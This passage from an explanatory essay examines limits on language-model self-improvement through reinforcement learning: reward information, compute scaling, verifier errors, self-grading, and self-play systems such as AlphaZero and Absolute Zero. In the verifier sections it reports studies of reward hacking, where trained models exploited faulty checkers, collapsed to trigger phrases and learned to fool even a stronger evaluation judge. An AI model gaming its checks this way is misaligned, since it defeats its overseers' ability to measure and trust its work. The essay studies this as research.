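Another argument for a limit starts from how little information a pass/fail reward carries. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result of one attempt is worth on average

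h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is 50%. At a success rate of 10% it is 0.47 bits, at 1% it is 0.08, and at one in a million it is about 0.00002. It is also 0.08 at 99%, because a success is then hardly a surprise.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information a model gets from reinforcement learning and from pretraining. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, which provides perhaps 3 bits even late in the process. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens before it gets a reward, which then provides at most 0.0001 bits per token. On a long programming task, it may write a million tokens first, which lowers the maximum to 0.000001 bits per token. Ord estimated that switching to reinforcement learning cuts the information available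 per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

This limits how fast a model can learn but doesn't cap the ability it can eventually reach. Collecting a million bits takes at least a million attempts at a 50% success rate and about 12.4 million at 1%. The total can keep growing as long as the model has tasks it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. It stops growing if the model masters every task it has, which is the problem of the fixed task set again. Ord himself points out that DeepMind's Go and Atari programs used reinforcement learning to go far beyond human ability.

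A small amount of information can also have a large effect. The pass/fail results of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts carried at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte, yet they were enough to produce its large gain in contest mathematics. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) attributes such gains to the fact that a reward concerns success at the task, whereas most of the information in pretraining concerns the exact wording of a text. The essay notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it provides a correction at every token. But according to the essay, reinforcement learning needs a strong base model, because it could not teach a task that requires a great deal of new information, such as learning a language from nothing.

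Ord suspects that the shortage of information limits the range of tasks models improve at more than how good they get at each one. Pretraining improved models at thousands of things that nobody had chosen as targets, while reinforcement learning mainly improves them at the tasks developers select. This is a serious obstacle to superintelligence, which has to cover virtually all domains. Developers would have to train on more domains, but this doesn't show that performance in any of them has a maximum.

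### The price of further gains

Ord also tried to estimate how much computing power reinforcement learning needs in practice. Companies publish little about this, so *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) relies mainly on a few charts from OpenAI. It compares training with inference, the computing a model does while it answers. For o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, 100 times as much inference raised the score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much computing power. A later chart, which included the successor model o3, showed a roughly similar rate, with a 10,000-fold increase in training raising the score from 26% to 88%.

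Ord then extended the comparison to generations of models. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as its predecessor. Earlier estimates suggested that the same improvement would take 1,000 times as much inference compute, so by his ratio it would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

Scaling up reinforcement learning had seemed cheap because companies started with so little of it. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total training bill. If it costs as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord concluded that cheap scaling would end after a further factor of 10 or 100. A few weeks earlier, in the first version of his essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he had allowed for only a factor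 of 10.

These figures depend heavily on the slope of the curve. If a better algorithm doubled the slope, the factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100, and the factor of 1,000,000 to 1,000. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, points out that the best recipe in Khatri and colleagues' comparison had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at much lower computing power than OpenAI used. Epoch AI also objects that Ord's slopes come from few data points. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year, so expensive answers soon become cheaper.

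In the online discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a commenter noted that reinforcement learning's low information rate cannot by itself explain a shallow slope. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computing power, the curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic axis but keep its slope. Ord agreed, and the two concluded that longer answers were part of the explanation. The answers from DeepSeek's model grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, the computing power grows with the square of that number. A hundred times the computing power then allows only ten times as many updates, which would halve the slope. Controlling the length of answers might recover some of the loss.

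Even if Ord's numbers are right, more computing power would still improve models, though companies may be unable to pay for it. That could slow AI progress for a long time, but it doesn't prove that progress has a limit. Companies have continued to improve their models since he wrote, but they rarely publish how much computing power went into each stage of training, so the improvement neither confirms nor refutes his estimate.

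### When training levels off early

An asymptote describes one model, one set of tasks and one training method. A plateau on easy tasks can hide large gains on harder ones, because small gains in accuracy per step compound over many steps, an effect that Wang and colleagues tested. If accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9%, the curve looks flat on a chart, but the success rate on tasks with 100 independent steps rises from 37% to 90%.

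A model can keep improving for a while even when it trains on the same problems repeatedly. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites experiments on Qwen models in which using each problem up to 25 times worked almost as well as using new ones. How soon a model's performance levels off also depends on what it learned before reinforcement learning began.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied this with very few training problems, with partly wrong answer keys, and with rewards based on the model's own outputs. They defined the saturation step as the first update at which the training reward comes within 1% of its highest value. With only eight mathematics problems to train on, the models differed widely:

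| Model | Saturation step | Gain by then on MATH-500, a mathematics test | Gain by then on SCP-Hard, a science test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | 3.9 points |

Llama leveled off first and learned the least, because it had mostly memorized the answers. The important difference was that its written reasoning supported the final answer less often. A lack of variety doesn't explain the result, since Llama's outputs stayed more varied than Qwen's throughout.

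The team gave a Llama base model extra pretraining on mathematics and then trained it on solutions that included the full reasoning. Reinforcement learning then took longer to plateau, and the model's results on new problems improved in all three settings. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

Rahman and colleagues also found a case where the reward curve was misleading from the start. When they corrupted at least half of the answer key for the mathematics problems, the original Llama model did worse on new problems, but its training reward rose almost as before, apparently because the model could memorize wrong answers as easily as right ones.

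## The limits of whatever judges the answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model toward whatever the verifier accepts, which is why Llama earned almost as much reward from a corrupted answer key as from a correct one. This suggests that training can't improve a model beyond its judge's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a verifier used for training must be sound (its approvals track the truth), take much less computation to run than writing an answer does, and be robust, so that a model can't learn to get false answers approved. According to the paper, such verifiers exist only for formal proofs, running programs and games. Other fields rely on human raters, on language models acting as judges, or on reward models, which learn to predict the answers people prefer. All of these fail if training pushes hard enough against them.

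In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, the first version of the collapse paper, Zenil (2026) used a similar argument to explain why AlphaZero was not a counterexample. The rules of chess gave AlphaZero a perfect judge, but Zenil saw no such judge for language, reasoning or the physical world. He thought a learned judge would collapse just as a model trained on its own text does, and a model would exploit any fixed proxy, such as a program that matches strings. If so, only domains with a formal, executable check would escape his theorems.

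This doesn't follow from the theorems, which describe a model that keeps retraining on its own samples. A reward model that people train once and then freeze may be wrong, but it doesn't decay. Zenil's definition of outside signal also includes feedback from an environment and doesn't require that feedback to be perfect. The remaining claim, that models exploit imperfect judges, has to be tested by experiment.

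### What a 5% error rate does

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are right, and that the verifier accepts all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 answers, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong, and 495 of the wrong ones pass. Only 100 of the 595 accepted answers, or about 17%, are right. In general, if a share p of the answers is right and a share f of the wrong ones passes, the share of accepted answers that are right is

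p / (p + f(1 − p)).

| Right answers before checking | Right among accepted, if 5% of wrong answers pass | Right among accepted, if 0.1% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

The same verifier is therefore much less useful on hard problems, the ones a self-improving system has to solve. But further rounds of training and filtering can raise accuracy above 17%. A right answer is 20 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so each round of filtering multiplies the odds of being right by 20. If a successor learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, it will be right 17% of the time. Filtering its answers in the same way raises that to 80%, and another round raises it to almost 99%.

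This calculation assumes that every wrong answer has the same 5% chance of passing. Suppose instead that the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 5% of the wrong ones, and rejects all the others. The first round again gives 17%, but accuracy then stays there instead of approaching 100%, because the verifier accepts all the remaining answers, right and wrong. Policy-gradient training could even lower the figure, since it raises the score of a common accepted answer faster than that of a rare one.

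Experiments show a similar contrast. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. For random errors, they use the quantity

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. J is the average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer, and it is 0.95 in the first example above. In theory, learning slows as J falls, stops when J is zero and goes backward when J is negative. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which brings J down to 0.2. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. The formula isn't reliable for every model, however, as a Llama model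 collapsed with only 30% of the rewards flipped.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The trained model's pass@1 was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the verifier instead wrongly rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", pass@1 leveled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. In another study, with a language model as the judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs came to contain only the phrase "Thought Process:".

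*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that random errors by the judge lowered the true score by only 0.008 in a test on published sets of rules. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also supports using imperfect judges. It trained models with judges of varying quality and used frontier models to score the results, although those could share some of the training judges' biases. Both titles can be right, because an imperfect judge is good enough until the model finds a reliable way to fool it.

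### Optimizing past the peak

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) provides the classic measurements of how this happens. Because human judgments are expensive, the study used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels. It then optimized answers against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by sampling n answers and keeping the one that the proxy scored highest. As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell.

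Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, in natural-logarithm units. When the method is to keep the best of n answers, the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the score would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, the best of about 24 million, it would be back where it started. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of the second d, so the decline is more gradual.

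The peak is a ceiling for one frozen proxy, and α and β change smoothly with the proxy's size. It is less clear how the peak depends on the number of human judgments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study varied this number but didn't identify an explicit law for its effect.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* calls the decline a "hard ceiling", but the paper's simulation has no such ceiling. A judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality picked the answer it scored highest out of N. At N = 4,096, it achieved 50.2% of a perfect judge's gain, which a perfect judge could match with fewer than 20 answers. This is very inefficient, but the gain keeps growing slowly and without limit as N increases.

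The simulation has no peak because it assumes that the judge stays equally reliable however unusual the answers become, but real judges often don't. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains that a verifier can agree with people about ordinary attempts and still fail on the attempts that training moves the policy toward. A study in Gupta and Joshi's review found a similar failure without any training against the judge. A verifier with no answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers, but this fell to 17% as the models writing the answers got stronger. Developers can retrain the judge on fresh judgments of the latest model's outputs, but they have to keep doing so.

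### Models that grade themselves

A model can also judge its own answers, but this helps only if it is better at recognizing right answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured the generation–verification gap in many models. This gap is how much accuracy improves when a model filters its answers by its own judgments. If a model is right 20% of the time and accepts 90% of its right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones, 43% of the answers it accepts are right, so the gap is 23 percentage points. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the filtering.

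A larger model doesn't necessarily have a larger gap. With one way of checking answers to grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters had relative gaps of 7.5%, −6.1% and 4.6%. A negative gap means the model's judgments made its selection worse.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that one kind of self-rewarding training reliably reaches a goal, but the goal is confidence. The reward for an answer y in round t is the log of the probability that the current model gives it:

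r_t(y) = log π_t(y).

The theorem concerns the share of questions on which the model, after T rounds with n samples each, still gives its own likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this share is at most

(1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here κ₀ is the average of 1/p, where p is the starting model's probability for its most likely answer, so κ₀ is large when that model is unsure. The influence of κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The constant c is the lowest probability that any round's model gives to its most likely answer on any question, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the second most likely. The proof assumes that c and γ stay above zero and that the ideal updated model is among those the training can represent.

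This bound does not depend on whether the answers are correct. The earlier three-answer policy gives the right answer, A, a probability of 0.2 and the wrong answers, B and C, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. If the reward and the KL penalty have equal weight, the ideal update squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. A falls to 10.5% after one round and 0.06% after three, while B rises to 65.8% and then 98.3%. This result meets the theorem's definition of success even though B is wrong.

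Accuracy can still improve, because the most likely answer is often right. If a model's average attempt is right 45% of the time, but its most likely answer is right on 60% of the questions, this training could raise its accuracy to 60%. Accuracy would then stop rising, because the ideal update never changes which answer is most likely, so in this case the starting model sets the limit.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* how self-grading can do harm. They trained a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on the same problems with different sources of reward, then tested it on six sets of contest and other mathematics problems.

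| Source of reward | Average accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Majority vote among the model's answers | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| The model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Two models' pooled answers | 37.5% | 52.8% |

The model that acted as its own judge ended up with about half its original accuracy. Majority voting worked better, but it makes its biggest mistakes where the model is confidently wrong. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts agree on a wrong answer, three are right, and one gives a different wrong answer. The vote rewards the 12 but not the three, so 15 of the 16 rewards are mistaken. Training then makes the majority answer more likely, so the next vote is more lopsided.

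Tan and colleagues also deliberately altered rewards when training a smaller model and found that rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding rewards from right ones. As a remedy, they trained two models on different questions, used their pooled answers to set the rewards, and merged the models at the end. This method reached about 96% of the accuracy achieved by training with the answer key. However, every method without an answer key improved accuracy on a single try but left pass@8 below that of the untrained model, so the trained models solved a narrower range of problems.

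Short runs can make self-generated rewards look more reliable than they are. At the start of one majority-vote experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers varied so much that few matched even a wrong majority, so most of them correctly went unrewarded. In a longer study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 updates while the reward itself kept rising. All the self-generated rewards in that study eventually led to collapse, the most stable after about 1,000 updates.

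*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested self-criticism without any training. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash revised their own answers over ten rounds in 144 sequences of arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection tasks. In the half without outside checks, the amount of text changed per round, measured by edit distance, fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in the later ones. In the other half, an outside check in the third round led to a 28% rebound. Chen and colleagues conclude that one outside check can be the difference between a loop that improves and one that repeats itself.

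A measure of rewording is limited evidence for that conclusion, since a model that has found the right answer should also stop changing it. DeVilling's better evidence is that accuracy on the arithmetic and programming tasks didn't improve without checks. But the models were small and old by 2026 standards, and asking a model to reread its answer is a weak form of self-improvement.

A loop can also fail when its judge works properly. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competitive programming, with an external program grading the code. In one run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 updates and then fell to nearly zero by update 200. Repeated shorter runs showed the same rise and fall, and penalties for changing the model too much didn't prevent the fall.

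Lin then chained ten campaigns of 20 updates each. The model finished at 11.8% with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and at 20.7% with GRPO. Stopping each REINFORCE campaign near its best point gave 22.2%. With both algorithms, the model lost about 17 percentage points between the peak and the end of a campaign. These failures come from the training method, so they don't show that the grader sets a ceiling. A copy of the model saved at update 50 of the long run would still be the version that scored 81%.

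### From proof checkers to self-confidence

Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by reliability, with proof checkers at the top, followed by running and testing programs, then learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence and self-agreement. In the papers they surveyed, loops with higher-ranked verifiers tended to improve more. They call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

The error rates in Gupta and Joshi's review support the order in a rough way:

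| Verifier | Examples of measured errors |
|---|---|
| Proof checker | An audit of five benchmarks made 4,833 findings, such as empty or unprovable statements and loopholes in the testing software |
| Test suite | On 28.5% of sampled programming tasks, an attacker found code that was known to be wrong but passed |
| Language model as judge | Accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500 |
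| Model's own majority answer | Wrong on 25.9% of MATH-500 questions and 73.3% of questions from the 2024 AIME |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and the test suites were deliberately attacked. The first row shows that even the best verifier covers only part of the problem. A proof checker certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended question.

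The results of Tan and colleagues fit the top of the ranking better than the bottom. An answer key gave better average accuracy than any self-generated reward. But majority voting, a form of self-agreement, easily beat using the model as a judge, although the ranking places judges higher. One could answer that a model judging its own work isn't an independent judge and belongs at the bottom too.

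The verifier's effect is also hard to separate from the subject's. Mathematics and programming have the most reliable verifiers, but they also have plenty of training text and many problems that divide into smaller steps. A more accurate verifier doesn't always train a better model, either. Gupta and Joshi report that replacing a common mathematics checker with a far more accurate one added only 0.8 percentage points. The ranking is useful for building a loop, but nobody has a formula for predicting where the loop will stop from the verifier's quality.

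### Judging what one could not produce

Even if the verifier limits a self-improvement loop, the limit need not be at the human level, because recognizing a good answer can be much easier than producing one. The argument for a human ceiling depends on equating the two abilities. Anyone patient enough can multiply two 300-digit numbers and check that they give a certain product, but finding the two numbers from the product may be beyond every living mathematician. A judge of ordinary ability can therefore train a system to do things that the judge could never do.

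For language models too, judging an answer can be easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that they consistently learned to verify a fact before they could state it. At some points in training, they verified facts well above chance but could state almost none. The gap usually shrank as training continued and both abilities approached their maximum, so the advantage can help early on but may not last.

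*Verify to Amplify* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. A generator proposes steps of reasoning one at a time, and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. The paper proves that the probability of ending with a wrong chain of reasoning is at most the probability that the verifier accepts at least one wrong step. The generator's own errors mostly slow the system down or lead it to answer "I don't know".

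In the 20-step task described earlier, a model with an even chance of getting each step right succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks every step, the model needs about 40 proposed steps on average to finish. If the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of bad steps, the finished chain is still right about 82% of the time. The verifier's errors limit how far one can trust the result, but they don't confine the system to problems that the generator or the verifier could solve alone.

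This requires a verifier that can judge individual steps. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that such a verifier can be learned from examples in some settings. One of its results assumes a finite set of possible steps and covers verifiers that never accept faulty reasoning but do accept the correct reference solutions to most problems. The possible steps in an argument about economic policy don't obviously form a finite set.

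Judging an answer is sometimes harder than producing one. Someone can hide a security hole in a large program in an afternoon, and a reviewer may never find it. Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If one judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent judges picks it about 98% of the time. But in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading language models shared so many errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. Human reviewers with the same training may also share errors.

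Some answers can also be tested against reality instead of being judged by people. An experiment can show that a drug fails even if every expert expected it to work, and a product can fail in the market even if its designers admired it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* itself proposes rewards that depend on real-world outcomes. Such tests, which science has always relied on, have no built-in limit at the human level.

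Profit is a proxy that a system could raise through fraud, and experiments are slow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts, and 1,000 laboratories that each finished one experiment a week would need about a century to run that many. A system that chose its experiments well might need far fewer. But in fields without good simulations, slow experiments could delay self-improvement for a long time, even if they don't impose a maximum.

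### Judges that learn

Developers can also train the verifier. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, noted that a model often can't find the flaw in a plausible solution by itself but can when it also sees a correct solution. They used the model with access to correct solutions as a teacher and trained a copy without access to give the same feedback.

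They then took a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. They continued its training in a loop in which the new verifier criticized each solution, the model revised it, and an answer key determined the final reward. Even without the verifier, the model's pass@1 rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems, and from 10.7% to 14.7% on problems that the original model had never solved in 32 attempts. The same number of additional updates with ordinary RLVR brought no improvement.

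The judge doesn't have to be stronger than the model it judges. When the original 8-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, a trained verifier half its size helped almost as much as a full-size one. After repeated revisions, the score was 26.4% with the smaller verifier and 27.4% with the larger.

The experiment is weaker evidence for trained judges than its headline result suggests. When the model criticized its own work during training, without a trained verifier, its first-attempt accuracy on the two groups of problems combined rose from 23.7% to 29.8%. With the trained verifier, it reached 31.2%, so about four-fifths of the gain came from practice at revising. The trained verifier made more difference when it could also help at test time. Accuracy after 20 rounds was then 43.3%, compared with 39.4% with self-criticism. Both versions relied on an answer key for their rewards, and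 the trained verifier had also learned from full solutions, which don't exist for unsolved problems.

A loop that trains its own judge could go much further than one with a fixed judge. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* starts from the conjecture that self-improvement comes from the gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to verify solutions. Suppose both abilities are rated on the same open-ended scale and the verifier starts 200 points ahead. If each round closes half of the remaining gap and the verifier stays the same, the solver's total gain approaches 200 points.

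Suppose the verifier gains r points for every point the solver gains. The solver's total gain is then 200/(1 − r), which is 400 points if r is 0.5 and 2,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1, the gap never closes and there is no ceiling. This is Chalmers's proportionality thesis again, applied to judging. Nobody has measured r over many rounds, but Wu and Raghunathan found that ordinary RLVR on the solver made it only marginally better at verification, so judging may need to be trained separately.

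But a judge that improves itself also needs a judge. If it measures progress by agreement with its own standards, it can become more consistent while staying wrong, like the model in Fu and colleagues' theorem. Adding a second judge to supervise the first may only move the problem to the second. When Wu and Raghunathan used GPT-5.2 to grade their verifier's feedback, it had little effect. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, switching to judges that reason before they decide didn't stop the trained model from exploiting them. The model learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used to measure true quality.

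Chen and colleagues describe a further failure, frame lock-in, that better judging of answers wouldn't fix. A loop with a reliable judge can keep improving at a task that is no longer worth doing. They point out that detecting this requires a standpoint outside the loop's own criteria.

A judge doesn't need outside confirmation of every verdict, though. In a study reported by Gupta and Joshi, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented majority-vote training from collapsing when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another study, models trained with majority answers screened by a proof checker averaged 35.40% on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% for models trained with the true answers. Chen and colleagues note that no one has established how little outside correction is enough.

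## Self-play and formally checked tasks

The rules of chess determine who has won, and they stay accurate however long a program trains, so a program can play itself millions of times without a person or a learned model to judge its games. Proof checkers and programs that run code provide a similar check on language models' answers.

Zenil's collapse theorems do not cover self-play because the rules of the game provide grounding. A program that plays itself produces all its own training data, but the result of each game depends on the rules as well as on the program's probabilities.

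### How AlphaZero improved

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the five-step loop that trained AlphaZero.

1. The network proposes moves. It gives each legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. Search tests the proposals. The program simulates many continuations, favoring moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions or have had few tries so far. Each move's share is the fraction of simulations that began with it.
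3. The program plays a whole game this way, choosing the moves for both sides.
4. The rules decide whether the game is a win, a draw or a loss.
5. The network learns. Training moves its probabilities toward the search's shares and its estimates toward the actual result.

The quantity that training makes as small as possible is

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the result, v is the network's estimate of it, and pₐ and πₐ are the network's probability and the search's share for move a. The last term keeps the weights, θ, small.

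The middle term is the same imitation penalty as in self-training, and it is again smallest when the copy is exact, but here the network copies the results of a search. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search finds that the third wins a piece a few moves later. Of 100 simulations, the search devotes 15, 10 and 75 to the three moves. The network then learns to give them probabilities of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.75, so next time it favours the third move even before searching. The next search starts from these better probabilities and can find still better moves.

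Search can also go wrong, because it relies on the network's estimates of positions it doesn't play out to the end. If the network overrates a kind of position, the search will favor moves that lead to it. The first term of the formula corrects this. If the network estimated +0.6 and the game ended in a loss, the squared error is 2.56, and training lowers the estimate. Without rules to determine the result, the network could keep overrating a bad position indefinitely, and the search could keep reinforcing the error.

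AlphaZero started from random weights, with no human games to learn from. It overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, and Elmo, the 2017 champion at shogi (Japanese chess), in under two. About 5,000 specialized chips generated the games, while only 64 trained the networks. Silver and colleagues then played matches of 100 games:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
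|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing better which positions to examine. During training, it also discovered and often played the 12 openings most popular with human players.

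A system that learns only from its own games can therefore go far beyond the best humans. However, AlphaZero did so only at board games, with a separate network for each one. Besides results that can be judged exactly, self-play in these games provides an opponent that is always as strong as the learner, so the games never become too easy or hopelessly hard. Even this progress may eventually stop. Many experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, and two perfect players who always drew would learn nothing from their results.

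### Three conditions for a closed system

Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, generalizes from such cases in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). He imagines an agent in a closed system and an observer outside it who measures the agent's performance. The agent never receives the observer's verdicts, so it has to learn from a stand-in inside the system, such as a reward function. Schaul argues that the agent can master any desired capability if three conditions hold.

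The feedback must be informative and stay aligned with what the observer wants. The agent's experience must cover everything the observer cares about. Good feedback doesn't guarantee this coverage, because a reward that ranks the best behavior first doesn't help an agent that never tries that behavior. The agent also needs enough memory and computing power. Other researchers describe these three requirements as limits, which they attribute to the judge, to sampling and to computing power.

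Schaul's position paper doesn't prove that the conditions are enough. His main evidence is that fairly simple reinforcement learning has repeatedly solved hard problems when given enough experience and computing power. The claim that the conditions are enough is also close to true by definition, since one could describe almost any failure as a lack of feedback, coverage or capacity. The conditions are more useful for explaining why a particular loop has stopped than for predicting that one will continue.

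As an example, Schaul describes a system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The system contains an agent that writes proofs, a list of theorems and conjectures, and Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof line by line. The agent earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement on the list. It can also add intermediate results to a second list, which starts empty. As it accumulated results it could reuse, it would prove more and more of the first list, until it could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

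Schaul says that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem, but he thought that none of the methods used to train language models in 2024 solved it for language in general. Predicting the next word uses real text but isn't aligned with what people want from the model. Human judgments are aligned, but they come from outside the system, so it is no longer closed, and a reward model trained on them can be exploited.

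### Language models that write their own problems

A language model that trains alone has no opponent to keep its problems at the right difficulty. In *Absolute Zero*, the model writes the problems itself. Liu and colleagues consider this closer to an automatic curriculum. They point out that it is not self-play in the game-theoretic sense, since the writer of a problem doesn't win when the solver loses.

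Each task in *Absolute Zero* consists of a program, an input and an output. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Python checks the answers. It also rejects any proposed program that crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs when run twice.

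The model also earns a reward for the problems it writes. The reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of its attempts that solve the problem, but a problem it always or never solves earns nothing. A problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved seven times earns 0.125. The rule therefore favors problems that the model can only just solve.

The team started the loop with a single program, which returned its input unchanged. These are the average scores on coding and mathematics tests:

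| Model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people. Its mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although it had practiced only on code. Human data still contributed a great deal through pretraining, because "zero" refers only to the training after pretraining. The smallest model seemed to level off on tasks like those it trained on, while the two larger Qwen models were still improving after 200 updates.

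Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, took away the Python check as well. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer serves as the answer key. If a share p of the answers agrees with it, the Challenger earns

1 − 2|p − ½|,

less a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when p is 50%, which is also where a pass/fail result carries the most information. Only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree go into the Solver's training.

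After three rounds, the average mathematics score had risen by 6.49 points for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and by 2.68 points for a 3-billion-parameter model from another family. The Qwen model's average on tests of general reasoning rose from 26.3% before training to 31.2% with the filter, but only to 26.7% without it.

The gains didn't last at any model size that Huang and colleagues tested, though they lasted longer in larger models. The 0.6-billion-parameter model did best in the first round and then got worse, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before its score fell. This fits the earlier evidence that majority voting can improve a model for a while and then reinforce its mistakes.

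### Why the loops stall

A self-play loop can use outside checks to decide which problems enter training and to mark the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) switched these checks on and off separately. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write Python programs and predict what the programs would print. The check on problems, which they call a gate, admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. They repeated the experiment with a simple language of 15 operations, in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number.

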